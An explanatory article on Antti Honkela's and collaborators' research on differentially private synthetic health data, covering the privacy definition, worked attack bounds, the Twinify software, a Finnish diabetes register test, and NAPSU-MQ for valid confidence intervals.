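# Antti Honkela on differentially private synthetic data and the Twinify software

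## Why share synthetic health data, and what differential privacy guarantees

Synthetic data are artificial records sampled from a statistical model of real ones. A synthetic health register has the same columns as the original (ages, diagnoses, prescriptions), but no row should correspond to an actual patient. Antti Honkela, professor of data science at the University of Helsinki, and Finnish colleagues develop ways to make such data from sensitive records, so that researchers can work with the artificial version. Their method relies on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can influence an algorithm's output. Their open-source package Twinify automates the process, and they call the result a synthetic twin of the real dataset.

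Honkela leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning group in Helsinki. According to the University of Helsinki's *People* page, Honkela also coordinates research on private and secure AI at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) and advises the Finnish government on the privacy of health data. Honkela's group works on synthetic data with Samuel Kaski's group at Aalto University. Joonas Jälkö wrote a doctoral thesis on private Bayesian inference in Kaski's group and later joined Honkela's as a postdoctoral researcher. Jälkö and Lukas Prediger of Aalto contributed equally to the paper that introduced Twinify. Ossi Räisä, whose thesis Honkela supervised, led the work on drawing valid statistical conclusions from synthetic data.

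### Why removing names is not enough

Research on personalised treatment needs large amounts of patient data, but patients have good reasons not to hand them over. In FCAI's *Twinify solves data privacy issues* (2020), for example, Kaski was unwilling to give personal genomic information to an insurance company without deciding precisely what the company could do with it. The usual compromise is to delete names and identity numbers, but anyone who holds a second dataset with some of the remaining details, such as a birth year, a home town or the date of an operation, can match the two. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, calls simple anonymisation fragile because a data holder can hardly predict every way someone might query or link a large dataset.

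Genomes are an even harder case. In his lecture slides *Differentially private Bayesian learning*, Honkela (2017) pointed out that a genome inherently identifies its owner, that it cannot be replaced after a leak, and that a leak also affects the owner's relatives.

Publishing only averages can also reveal an individual's data, as an example from the same slides shows. A school releases average weights only for groups of more than 20 students. Bob, who wants to keep his weight private, is in a class with 25 others. Suppose the school releases an average of 44.5 kg for all 26 students and 44 kg for the 25 others. Both releases follow the rule, but the total weights are 1,157 kg and 1,100 kg, and subtracting one from the other reveals that Bob weighs 57 kg.

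Synthetic data are meant to contain no real rows to match, but the model that generates them learns from real rows and may memorise some of them. In the extreme case, a "model" could simply store the original table and return rows from it at random. Real machine-learning systems can memorise pieces of their training data, and researchers quoted in Science|Business' *CSC, Riken working together on privacy-preserving machine learning models* warned that people who receive a trained model may be able to recover sensitive data from it. Privacy is in tension with usefulness, because synthetic data are useful to the extent that they resemble the original. Honkela asked in the University of Helsinki's *Synthetic data can protect privacy*: "How do you combine similarity to the original and anonymity?"

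Synthetic data made without differential privacy are usually more accurate. However, they have no formal guarantee and are at risk of attacks that disclose private information, according to the summary of Räisä's thesis in the University of Helsinki's *Ossi Räisä defends his PhD thesis* (2025). Buyers of commercial tools may not notice whether theirs use differential privacy. *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) quotes documentation from one vendor, Tonic.ai, saying that differential privacy is off by default.

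### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here M is the whole procedure that turns real data into what the data holder releases, such as an average or a fitted model. It must be random, so two runs on the same data can give different results. D and D′ are two versions of the real data that differ in one person's record. Pr(M(D) ∈ S) is the probability that the released result falls in the set S when M runs on D, and the right-hand side contains the corresponding probability for D′. Since the inequality must hold for every such pair, it also holds with D and D′ swapped.

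Epsilon (ε) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. They can differ by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 55 at ε = 4. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, loosely the probability that the epsilon bound fails. Smaller values of either mean stronger privacy. The guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy when δ = 0 and "approximate" otherwise. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), which Honkela co-wrote, notes that practitioners often set δ somewhat below one divided by the number of people in the data.

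Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm that generates the synthetic data. Nobody can verify it by looking at the table alone, since an algorithm without the guarantee could have produced the same table.

Algorithms usually meet the definition by adding random noise, and Honkela went back to Bob to show how. If every student weighs between 30 and 60 kg, changing one student's weight can move the average of N students by at most 30/N kg. The school adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked, symmetric bell shape) with scale 30/(N·ε) kg and releases the noisy average. The attacker then tries the same subtraction as before. Honkela simulated both sides:

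| ε | Students (N) | Average error of the released mean | Average error of the attack on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.12 kg | 4.49 kg |
| 1 | 25 | 1.20 kg | 45.04 kg |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.00 kg | 447.56 kg |
| 1 | 250 | 0.12 kg | 45.18 kg |
| 0.1 | 250 | 1.20 kg | 450.60 kg |

At ε = 1, the attacker's estimate of Bob's weight is off by 45 kg on average, more than the whole range of possible weights, while the class average is off by little more than a kilogram. At ε = 10, the attacker gets within about 4.5 kg, which is real information about Bob. The comparison between 25 and 250 students matters most for health registers, because it shows that differential privacy reduces accuracy much less for large datasets than for small ones. With ten times as many people, the released mean is ten times more accurate, but the attack does no better because the attacker has to multiply the noisy average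 by N, which also multiplies the noise.

### What an attacker can learn

Epsilon is easier to interpret as a limit on an attacker's certainty. Leave delta aside, and take an attacker who knows every record in a dataset except one, and who thinks it equally likely that a certain person's record is or is not there. The attacker sees the output r. Write p for the probability of r if the record is in the data and p′ for its probability if not. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should now believe that the record is in the data with probability

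p / (p + p′) = 1 / (1 + p′/p).

Differential privacy keeps p′/p from falling below e^−ε, so this belief cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^−ε). That limit is about 73% at ε = 1 and about 98% at ε = 4. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021) derives this bound for sequences of outputs and finds that it can be tight in practice.

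A formula in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (Pankova and Laud, 2019) implies that an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so a weaker initial suspicion leads to a lower maximum certainty. Someone who starts with a 1% suspicion that a person is in the data can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 36% at ε = 4. That is a large difference for a register of patients with a stigmatised disease, where being listed reveals the diagnosis.

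All these numbers are upper limits for an unusually well-informed attacker, and most attackers will learn less. But the limits are above zero, so a vendor who promises that re-identification is impossible is promising more than differential privacy guarantees. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a very similar promise as its example of the claims its differential privacy guidelines should help organisations evaluate.

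### Two meanings of "neighbouring"

The definition compares datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, which researchers interpret in two ways. In the replace-one (or substitute) version, D′ has the same number of records as D, but one has different contents. In the add/remove version, D′ has one record more or one fewer. The group used replace-one in *Privacy-preserving data sharing via probabilistic modeling* (Jälkö, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2021) and add/remove in *twinify* (Jälkö, Prediger and colleagues).

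Add/remove fits the question in the example above, which is whether a person is in the data at all. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) calls it very natural because it matches the position of someone deciding whether to opt out. A drawback is that neighbouring datasets differ in size, so the exact number of records also becomes private information.

The add/remove and replace-one versions of differential privacy protect different information. Suppose an attacker knows that a neighbour is in a national diabetes register, because everyone with the diagnosis is, and wants to find out whether the neighbour also has a record of alcohol abuse. The attacker is then choosing between two possible versions of the neighbour's record, which is the replace-one comparison. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add/remove guarantee still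 gives some protection, but the bound has to cover both steps. An algorithm with parameters ε and δ under add/remove has parameters 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ under replace-one. An advertised ε of 1 therefore becomes 2, and the ceiling for an attacker who starts with even odds rises from 73% to 88%.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), including Jälkö and Honkela, tested whether this difference shows up in practice. They trained models under differential privacy with either a target record or a specially constructed substitute, then tried to tell from the result which one they had used. The leakage they measured sometimes exceeded the add/remove figure but stayed within the replace-one figure. Since most software libraries for private training report the add/remove figure, a data holder who mainly wants to protect what the records contain can easily overestimate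 the protection. Doubling epsilon is the safe conversion when nothing else is known about the algorithm, but analysing the specific algorithm under replace-one can give a lower epsilon.

### Why one release beats many queries

A data holder could keep the real data and answer analysts' questions one at a time, with noise, but the privacy losses accumulate. Under the simplest composition rule, the epsilons of successive answers add up, as do the deltas. Four answers at ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 4, which raises the attacker's upper bound from 73% to 98%.

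The data holder therefore has to fix a total, the privacy budget, and divide it among all the questions analysts will ask. In Bob's class, a budget of ε = 1 used on a single average gives an error of 1.2 kg. Splitting it over ten averages leaves 0.1 for each and raises the error to 12 kg, which makes the answers close to useless. When the budget runs out, the data holder has to stop answering. Adding up the losses overstates the total for many algorithms, and Antti Koskela has led research in Honkela's group on more exact accounting. But as Honkela explained in NVIDIA's *Meet the Researcher*, the loss still increases with each access to the data.

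The way around this is post-processing immunity. Anything that someone computes from a differentially private output, without going back to the real data, has the same guarantee as the output itself, regardless of their computing power or outside information. To see why, let g be any calculation on the output, and T any set of results of that calculation. The result is in T exactly when the original output is in the set of outputs that g maps into T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality already covers it.

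Synthetic data make use of both rules. The data holder fits a model to the real records under differential privacy and uses the privacy budget on that step. Sampling artificial records from the model is post-processing, as is every analysis of those records, so the data holder can draw as many as anyone wants. Jälkö told FCAI that this permits "an unlimited number of future analyses on the synthetic data" without further privacy concerns. But returning to the real records to fit a second model, or to tune the settings of the first, causes further privacy loss.

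Whether a single synthetic release is more accurate than answering each query separately depends on the data and the number of queries. Jälkö and colleagues compared the two approaches on a dataset about mobile phone apps, with a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The purpose-built alternative to synthetic data added noise directly to the covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of variables varies together) and split the budget evenly over the expected number of queries. The synthetic data were already more accurate at ten queries. On a second dataset, from the US census, the purpose-built method did better when queries were few and ε was large. A data holder who knows the one number that researchers need should probably just release that number with noise, but health registers can rarely predict what their users will need.

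## Making the synthetic data: choosing a model, fitting it privately and running Twinify

Before generating artificial records, a data holder has to decide which patterns in the real ones the model should capture. Many earlier methods for private synthetic data left this to a general-purpose model, such as a neural network, that can in principle learn any pattern. In a 2021 paper in *Patterns*, Jälkö and colleagues argued that such a model may need an infeasible amount of data. It has to learn from scratch what the people who run a register already know, for instance that nobody who is still alive has a cause of death, and the noise added for privacy makes the learning harder. They proposed that the data holder build this knowledge into a probabilistic model before fitting it to the records. Honkela and Kaski were the paper's joint senior authors.

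### From a model to synthetic records

A probabilistic model is a formula p(x | θ) for the probability of a record x, given some unknown parameters θ. The data holder also chooses a prior distribution, which describes the values of θ that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the real records X gives the posterior distribution p(θ | X), which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards. New records x̃ come from the posterior predictive distribution:

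p(x̃ | X) = ∫ p(x̃ | θ) p(θ | X) dθ.

The integral averages the model's predictions over all values of θ, weighted by how plausible each one is. For each synthetic record, the software draws a new value of θ from the posterior and then draws the record from the model with that value, so it does not need to calculate the integral.

Jälkö and colleagues mostly used a mixture model, which describes the population as K overlapping groups, or components:

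p(x | θ, π) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | θⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾).

Here πₖ is the share of people in component k, xⱼ is the j-th feature (a column of the table, such as age), and θⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the parameters of that feature in that component. The product means that features are independent within a component, so correlations in the whole table come from differences between components.

Suppose half the population belongs to a component where 10% have diabetes and 10% have high blood pressure, and the other half to one where both rates are 50%. Overall, 30% have each condition. If the two were unrelated, 9% of people would have both, but the mixture gives 13% (half of 1% plus half of 25%). With enough components, a mixture can approximate any distribution. But each component adds parameters, which makes the model harder to learn under differential privacy. The group used 10 components for tables with fewer than 20 features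 and 20 components for larger ones.

### Fitting the model with DPVI

The posterior is the only part of this procedure that depends on the real records, so it is the part that needs protection. The group fits it with differentially private variational inference (DPVI), which Jälkö, Onur Dikmen and Honkela introduced in 2017. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior, which is usually too hard to compute, with a simpler distribution that treats the parameters as independent. The algorithm starts from a rough guess and improves it in many small steps. In each step, it does the following:

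1. It picks a random subset of the records.
2. For each record, it computes a gradient, meaning the direction and distance in which that record would move the current guess.
3. It clips (shortens) every gradient that is longer than a fixed threshold, so that no single person can move the guess by more than a set amount.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise, and moves the guess accordingly.

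Clipping limits one person's influence so that a known amount of noise can hide it, as the 30 to 60 kg range does in the example of Bob's class. The privacy losses of all the steps add up to the total ε and δ. Drawing θ and then the records is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

DPVI's posterior is an approximation even without privacy noise, and it does not account for the extra uncertainty that the noise creates.

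### What prior knowledge can and cannot do

Differential privacy accounts only for what an algorithm learns from the real records. The data holder writes the model before the algorithm uses those records, so knowledge in the model improves the synthetic data without further privacy loss. This is the paper's central claim, and it holds as long as the knowledge comes from outside the dataset. A data holder who studies the real table to design a better model is using private information that ε does not cover.

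Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2009 that no computationally efficient differentially private method can produce synthetic data that preserve every property of the original dataset. They treated the properties as queries to be answered accurately from the synthetic data, which becomes infeasible as the set of queries grows. Jälkö and colleagues replied that researchers rarely need every property. If the synthetic data only have to preserve the most important ones, the set of queries stays bounded and the 2009 result no longer rules the method out.

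That seems right to me, but the data holder still has to guess which properties future analysts will consider important.

Jälkö's promise of unlimited future analyses applies only to privacy. If the model cannot represent a pattern in the original data, that pattern will be missing or distorted in the synthetic data, however many records the analyst draws.

### The test on diabetes and alcohol-related deaths

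Jälkö and colleagues tested the method on Finnish register data about 226,372 men and 208,148 women, with ten features per person. Earlier research on these data had found that people with diabetes die of alcohol-related causes more often than others, whether they are treated with oral drugs, insulin or both. Jälkö's team wanted to see whether an analyst with only the synthetic data would reach the same conclusion.

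The group compared three mixture models with increasing amounts of prior knowledge:

- The unstratified model had no special knowledge of the data.
- A second model described men and women separately, because the earlier study had found different patterns of alcohol-related death in the two sexes.
- The stratified model also separated people who died during the study from those who survived it.

Writing x′ for the remaining features, the stratified model is

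p(x) = p(sex) · p(dead | sex) · Σₖ πₖ p(x′ | component k, dead, sex).

Splitting the model by survival builds in two facts about the study. Survivors cannot have died of alcohol-related causes, so their part of the model leaves that feature out. Their follow-up also ended on 31 December 2012, so the model needs only its start date or its length, because each determines the other.

These facts come from the design of the study, so using them causes no privacy loss. The case is less clear for the difference between the sexes, which came from an earlier, non-private analysis of the same records, so ε does not strictly cover the decision to use it. However, the finding was already public, and the decision reveals very little.

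For each model, the group generated synthetic data 100 times at each of three privacy levels, with δ = 10⁻⁶, and repeated the original Poisson regression (a standard model for rates of events). They counted the finding as reproduced only if all three treatment groups had a higher risk than people without diabetes, each with p < 0.05. With the stratified model, the finding for men usually reappeared at ε = 1, but the finding for women reappeared reliably only at ε = 4. Using prior knowledge to choose the right model increased the success rate for men at ε = 1 by almost 40%. The p-values were calculated as if the synthetic records were real, which tends to make them too small, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

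The regression coefficients show how well the synthetic data preserved the size of each effect. The synthetic results are averages over 100 runs of the stratified model:

| Group | Cases | Real data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, oral drugs | 254 | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.591 | 0.887 |
| Women, both | 12 | 0.873 | 0.658 | 1.074 | 1.124 |
| Women, insulin | 117 | 1.680 | 0.910 | 1.313 | 1.521 |
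| Men, oral drugs | 1,052 | 0.435 | 0.412 | 0.538 | 0.532 |
| Men, both | 66 | 0.582 | 0.748 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| Men, insulin | 480 | 1.209 | 1.033 | 1.257 | 1.262 |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a rate ratio. In the real data, women on insulin alone died of alcohol-related causes at e^1.68 ≈ 5.4 times the rate of women without diabetes. The average coefficient at ε = 1 gives a ratio of 2.5. For men on insulin alone, the ratio falls much less, from 3.4 to 2.8.

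A data holder would normally release one synthetic dataset, but results varied considerably between runs. For women on insulin, ratios within one standard deviation of the average ranged from about 1.7 to 3.6. An analyst would probably conclude correctly that the risk is higher, but could badly underestimate how much higher.

Much of the difference between the sexes comes from the number of deaths, which was 2,312 among the men and 520 among the women. When the group sorted the coefficients by number of cases, the error fell roughly in proportion to one divided by that number. The strength of the effect also matters. The synthetic data reproduced the insulin finding more often than the oral-drug finding, even though more people were on oral drugs, because the effect of insulin was larger.

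The finding for women was also fragile in the real data. Jälkö and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the real female records and repeated the regression on each, and the finding was not statistically significant in about 30% of them. So even a perfect synthetic dataset could hardly be expected to reproduce it every time.

Some errors come from the model rather than from privacy. For men on both treatments, the coefficient moves further from the true 0.582 as privacy gets weaker, because the model itself converges to 0.864. In an earlier version of the paper, Jälkö, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2019) reported a run with 40 components instead of 10. Without privacy noise, five of the six coefficients moved closer to their true values. They did not report a run with 40 components and privacy noise, where the extra parameters would be harder to learn.

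*Patterns* classified the work as a proof of concept. In the paper's highlights, Jälkö and colleagues wrote that the usability of synthetic data is "conditional on the quality of the models".

### Mixture models and Bayesian networks

The group also tried a Bayesian network, a model that directly describes which features depend on which others. They fitted it with PrivBayes, an existing method that chooses the network of dependencies under differential privacy and then adds noise to the probabilities.

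Neither kind of model was always better. The phone dataset, Carat, recorded which of 96 apps each of 66,754 people had installed. The group measured accuracy by how far the covariance matrix of the synthetic data was from the real one. Bayesian networks were accurate when the table included few apps. As the number of apps grew, mixture models became more accurate, and they took a fraction of the computing time. Mixture models also preserved the regression coefficients better in the diabetes study.

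Bayesian networks did better than the mixture model on Adult, a US census dataset with 30,162 training records and 13 features, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high income. Predictions based on the Bayesian network's synthetic data were always more accurate than those of a classifier trained directly on the real data under differential privacy. Predictions based on the mixture model's synthetic data were more accurate only when privacy was strict and the direct method had to divide its privacy budget among 20 or more queries. The number of queries at which synthetic data become worthwhile therefore depends on the model.

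### Running Twinify

Twinify lets people who are not experts in differential privacy use this procedure. Kaski told FCAI that the group released it early, in 2020, to help with the scarcity of data during the pandemic. Prediger, Räisä, Jälkö and Jarkko Lehtiranta developed it, according to *About us* by DPBayes, the name under which the group publishes its code. Twinify does the private fitting with a second package from the group, which Prediger, Loppi and colleagues (2022) presented in *d3p*.

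The user supplies the real data as a CSV file and chooses between two methods, DPVI and NAPSU-MQ. DPVI works with numerical data, categorical data or both. NAPSU-MQ accounts for the privacy noise but accepts only categorical data. DPBayes' *Getting started* recommends NAPSU-MQ for fully categorical tables, unless they have so many columns that it becomes too slow.

For DPVI, the simplest option is automatic modelling. The user writes a text file that assigns a distribution to each column:

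```
Age: Poisson
Height (cm): Normal
Eye color: Categorical
```

Twinify then builds a mixture model with standard priors. It offers four distributions: normal for symmetric continuous values, Poisson for whole numbers, Bernoulli for yes-or-no features and categorical for everything else. The choice affects quality. For example, the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a component with a mean age of 50 has a standard deviation of about 7 years. The model therefore needs several components to cover an adult population.

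Users cannot express facts such as "survivors have no cause of death" with automatic modelling. To include them, they have to write a custom model in NumPyro, a Python framework for probabilistic models. The model describes a single record, and users can add functions to prepare the data and convert the results back.

Real health data usually have gaps. With DPVI, Twinify learns the probability q that a value is missing. When it generates a record, it leaves the value blank with probability q and otherwise draws one from the column's distribution. In the 2020 paper on the package, Jälkö and colleagues acknowledged that treating gaps as completely random is often too strong an assumption. The mixture model relaxes this assumption by letting q differ between components. For example, one component might represent patients who had few laboratory tests. NAPSU-MQ cannot model missing values.

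The user sets ε, and Twinify calculates how much noise to add during fitting. In the package documentation, Jälkö and colleagues describe values below 1 as strong privacy and values below 2 as still reasonable. By default, the library version makes 1,000 passes through the data and uses about 1% of the records in each step, which comes to 100,000 noisy steps. Doubling the number of passes roughly doubles the variance of the noise in each step, so longer training can make the result worse.

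Tuning the settings on the real records after a poor result weakens the privacy guarantee. DPBayes' *FAQ* recommends finding good settings on a similar public dataset first, though this may be difficult for an unusual register.

The noise must also be unpredictable. Twinify uses a cryptographically secure random number generator, but users can fix its starting value, or seed, to make a run repeatable. Anyone who knows the seed could reproduce the noise, so a fixed seed is suitable for testing, but any seed used for a real release should stay secret.

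Twinify saves the synthetic records as a CSV file and the fitted model as a separate file. By default, it draws new parameters for every record and puts all the records in one table. According to DPBayes' *twinify.napsu_mq package*, the library can also produce several separate tables, each from a single draw of the parameters. Analysts need these separate tables to calculate how uncertain their results are.

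### The COVID-19 demonstration and the package today

The group demonstrated Twinify in 2020 on patient data from the Albert Einstein Israelite Hospital in São Paulo. Other researchers had used the data to predict COVID-19 infection from routine laboratory tests. Jälkö and colleagues made synthetic versions with automatic modelling at ε = 1, 2 and 4, trained the same type of classifier on them, and tested it on real patients. They ran each setting ten times. At ε = 2, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on the real data. The accuracies in their chart are around 90% to 92%.

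Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other, so they also measured how well the classifier ranked infected patients above uninfected ones, and the results were reasonably good. Still, classification only requires the synthetic data to preserve the main relationship between test results and infection, which is easier than getting the size of each effect right, as the diabetes study required. In a poster from the same year, FCAI (2020) recommended the method for exploratory analysis and cautioned that "smaller details may suffer".

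In November 2026, version 2.0.0 was still the current release of Twinify on the Python Package Index, the standard source of Python software. A February 2026 copy of the group's GitHub project list shows that several projects had been updated that month, but Twinify and d3p had both last been updated on 3 September 2024. Twinify is still free to install, but new users may have to resolve incompatibilities with recent versions of the software it depends on.

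## Analysing the synthetic data: how to get confidence intervals that can be trusted

If an analyst runs a regression on a synthetic table in ordinary statistical software, the reported confidence interval will usually be too narrow. The software treats every row as a real person, so it allows for only one round of sampling error. Error actually enters three times: when the real records are sampled from a population, when the data holder adds privacy noise, and when the synthetic records are sampled from the fitted model. If the analyst asks for ten times as many synthetic records, the interval shrinks to about a third of its width, although the extra records add no information about the population.

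An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over repeated experiments. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If there is no privacy noise and the synthetic table is as large as the original, the estimate contains two equal rounds of sampling error. The interval accounts for only one of them, so its coverage is about 83%. Privacy noise lowers coverage further.

The diabetes study ran its significance tests in this way. Jälkö and colleagues also counted only how often a real finding reappeared in the synthetic data, which gives little information about how often the procedure would produce a false one. Confidence intervals that are too narrow make both real and false findings more likely to appear.

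### How often noise looks like a discovery

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients in two groups of 250, and half of each group has a certain symptom. At ε = 0.1, the hospital might add Laplace noise with a scale of 20 people to each of the four counts (with and without the symptom, in each group). This noise typically creates a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups. An ordinary test on 500 records uses a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gap appears statistically significant (p-value near 0.01) even though it is entirely noise.

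Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, measured how often this happens. The team, from the University of Turku, drew two groups from the same normal distribution, so that any difference between them was false. They made private synthetic data and applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether two groups come from the same distribution. With a threshold of p < 0.05, a valid test should find a difference at most 5% of the time. They ran 1,000 repetitions with each of five generators:

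| Generator | Method | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed histogram | Adds noise to each bar of a histogram | Too many below ε = 5, but close to 5% at ε = 1 with 20,000 records |
| Private-PGM | Fits a model to noisy counts | Same pattern |
| MWEM | Adjusts a uniform distribution step by step to match noisy counts | Above 5% even at ε = 10 |
| DP GAN | Trains a neural network with noisy gradients | Very high, and higher when privacy was weaker |
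| Smoothed histogram | Samples from a flattened histogram | Under control at every ε |

The smoothed histogram instead often hid real differences, which the test detected reasonably well only when the original dataset was large and ε was at least 5. A private version of the U test run directly on the real data kept false positives near 5% at every ε and outperformed the tests on synthetic data.

In another experiment with simulated patients, tests detected real differences more often on synthetic data than on the original data, but only because the noise had created larger, false differences. A high rate of reproduced findings, like the one the diabetes study reported, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the false-positive rate.

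Montoya Perez's team did not test NAPSU-MQ or DPVI, though they cited the NAPSU-MQ paper among studies that call for noise-aware methods. Of the methods they tested, Private-PGM is the closest to NAPSU-MQ. It starts from the same kind of noisy counts but treats its fitted model as exact.

Removing the privacy noise may not solve the problem. In a letter to the journal, *Why Synthetic Discoveries are Not Only a Problem of Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (2025), Dehaene, Decruyenaere and colleagues pointed to their own simulations, in which generators without differential privacy also produced too many false discoveries. If the generator's statistical model is correct, a known formula can correct the standard errors. But deep-learning generators introduce biases that the formula does not cover, and a larger original dataset does not remove the risk. The Turku team agreed in *Response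 to Letter by Dehaene et al.* (2025) that the risk depends heavily on the method.

### NAPSU-MQ: noisy counts and many datasets

Räisä, Jälkö and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, proposed a remedy, with Kaski and Honkela as co-authors. The data holder generates many synthetic datasets, and the differences between them show how uncertain the result is. Donald Rubin had suggested this for ordinary synthetic data in 1993, adapting a technique for missing values. The Finnish group's contribution was to make the differences between datasets also reflect the privacy noise. Their algorithm, NAPSU-MQ, has five steps:

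1. The data holder chooses some combinations of columns, such as gender and income, and counts the people with each combination of values.
2. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every count. Replacing one person's record changes at most two counts in each table, by one each, so for k tables the noise has to grow in proportion to √(2k). Only this step and the counting use the real records, so generating many datasets causes no extra privacy loss.
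3. It describes the population with a maximum-entropy model, which can match the counts but assumes no other structure.
4. It infers which parameter values of that model are plausible, given the noisy counts and the known amount of noise.
5. It draws many sets of parameters, typically 100 in the group's experiments, and generates one synthetic dataset from each.

The model in step 3 gives a record x the probability

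p(x | θ) = exp(θ·a(x)) / Z(θ),

where a(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which counts the record adds to, θ contains one weight per count, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Step 4 then treats the noisy counts s̃ as a draw from a normal distribution:

s̃ ~ N(nμ(θ), nΣ(θ) + σ²I).

Here n is the number of real records, nμ(θ) is the list of counts the model predicts, nΣ(θ) is the ordinary variation between samples of n people, and σ² is the variance of the privacy noise. The data holder knows σ² exactly and can publish it, because the privacy guarantee does not depend on keeping it secret. When σ² is large, many values of θ are compatible with the counts, so the synthetic datasets differ more from one another.

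PGM, the method behind the Private-PGM generator above, uses the same family of models but keeps only the best-fitting θ. All its synthetic datasets therefore share the same error, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

### Combining the results with Rubin's rules

The analyst runs the same analysis on each of the m datasets and gets an estimate qᵢ with a variance vᵢ from each. The combined estimate q̄ is the average of the qᵢ. Its variance is

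T = (1 + 1/m)·b − v̄,

where v̄ is the average of the vᵢ and b is the variance of the estimates between datasets:

b = Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)² / (m − 1).

The formula has a minus sign where the version for missing data has a plus. Estimates vary between synthetic datasets both because each dataset comes from a different θ and because each is a random sample. Only the first source of variation reflects uncertainty about the population, so the formula subtracts v̄, which measures the second. Without privacy noise, and with synthetic datasets as large as the original, b is about twice v̄, so T is close to v̄, the variance the real data would have given.

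Suppose three datasets give regression coefficients of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, each with a variance of 0.01. An analyst with only one of them would report a standard error of √0.01 = 0.10. The combined estimate is 1.1, and b = (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. The variance is therefore

T = (4/3)·0.04 − 0.01 ≈ 0.043,

which gives a standard error of about 0.21, twice as large.

Three datasets are too few in practice. The interval uses a t-distribution with (m − 1)(1 − 1/r)² degrees of freedom, where r = (1 + 1/m)·b/v̄. The example has only about 1.3 degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends more than four standard errors in each direction. With 100 datasets and the same b and v̄, it would have about 56, and the interval would extend the usual two standard errors.

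T can also be negative by chance, especially with few synthetic datasets. When it is, Räisä and colleagues replace it with v̄ multiplied by the ratio of a synthetic dataset's size to the original's.

### How well the intervals worked

The group first tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the true answer. They generated 2,000 records with three yes-or-no variables. The first two were coin flips, and the third depended on them through a logistic regression with coefficients 1 and 0. They made 100 synthetic datasets, calculated 95% intervals for both coefficients, and repeated the whole experiment 100 times at each of several values of ε.

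NAPSU-MQ's intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Four existing generators, including PGM and PrivBayes, produced intervals that were too narrow, even at ε = 100, where there is almost no privacy noise. PGM's estimates were centred on the right values, so only the width of its intervals was wrong. Applying Rubin's rules to the output of the four generators did not help, because their datasets do not vary in the way the rules require. A fifth generator, PrivLCM, produced much wider intervals than necessary for ε above 0.25.

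The group then removed each part of the method in turn. The intervals were too narrow when the group used a single dataset. When it used many datasets but didn't account for the noise, the intervals were too narrow at strict privacy levels but accurate from ε = 1 upwards. That threshold applies to a simple table of 2,000 records and would differ for other data.

The main test used 46,043 records and ten columns of the Adult census data. The analysis was a logistic regression of high income on age, race and gender. Since nobody knows the true population values, the group checked how often the intervals contained the coefficients from the real data. Over 20 repeats, NAPSU-MQ was the only method with consistently accurate intervals. Running PGM several times and dividing the privacy budget between the runs made its intervals too wide.

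At ε = 1, NAPSU-MQ's intervals were not much wider than those from the real data, but one as narrow as the real data's 95% interval would have a confidence level of about 75%. The group chose some of the counts specifically for this regression and selected the others with a private algorithm that used a further ε of 0.5. Their reported values exclude this 0.5, so under simple addition the total ε for the result at ε = 1 was 1.5.

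Accuracy also required a lot of computing time. At ε = 0.1, fitting the model took almost ten hours on four processor cores, compared with 15 seconds for PGM. At ε = 1, fitting the model took just under four hours.

On a larger census dataset of 320,754 people who had served in the US military, PGM's intervals were accurate at ε = 0.3 and above, and badly overconfident only at ε = 0.1. A faster method may therefore give acceptable intervals for common outcomes in a national register, though rare outcomes still have small counts.

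### What the counts leave out

To use NAPSU-MQ, a data holder has to divide columns such as age or blood pressure into ranges. Its running time grows steeply when the chosen counts connect many columns.

A more serious limitation is that the counts must contain the information the analyst needs. Suppose the data holder counts every pair of age, gender and income, but not all three together, and an analyst wants to know whether income rises faster with age for men than for women. The maximum-entropy model includes no such difference, so all 100 datasets will show roughly none. Rubin's rules will give an interval around zero that may exclude the true value.

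*Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026) adapts the group's approach to estimating treatment effects. One variant widens the confidence interval by an estimate of the error from incomplete counts. An analyst who receives only the synthetic data can at least ask which counts the data holder used.

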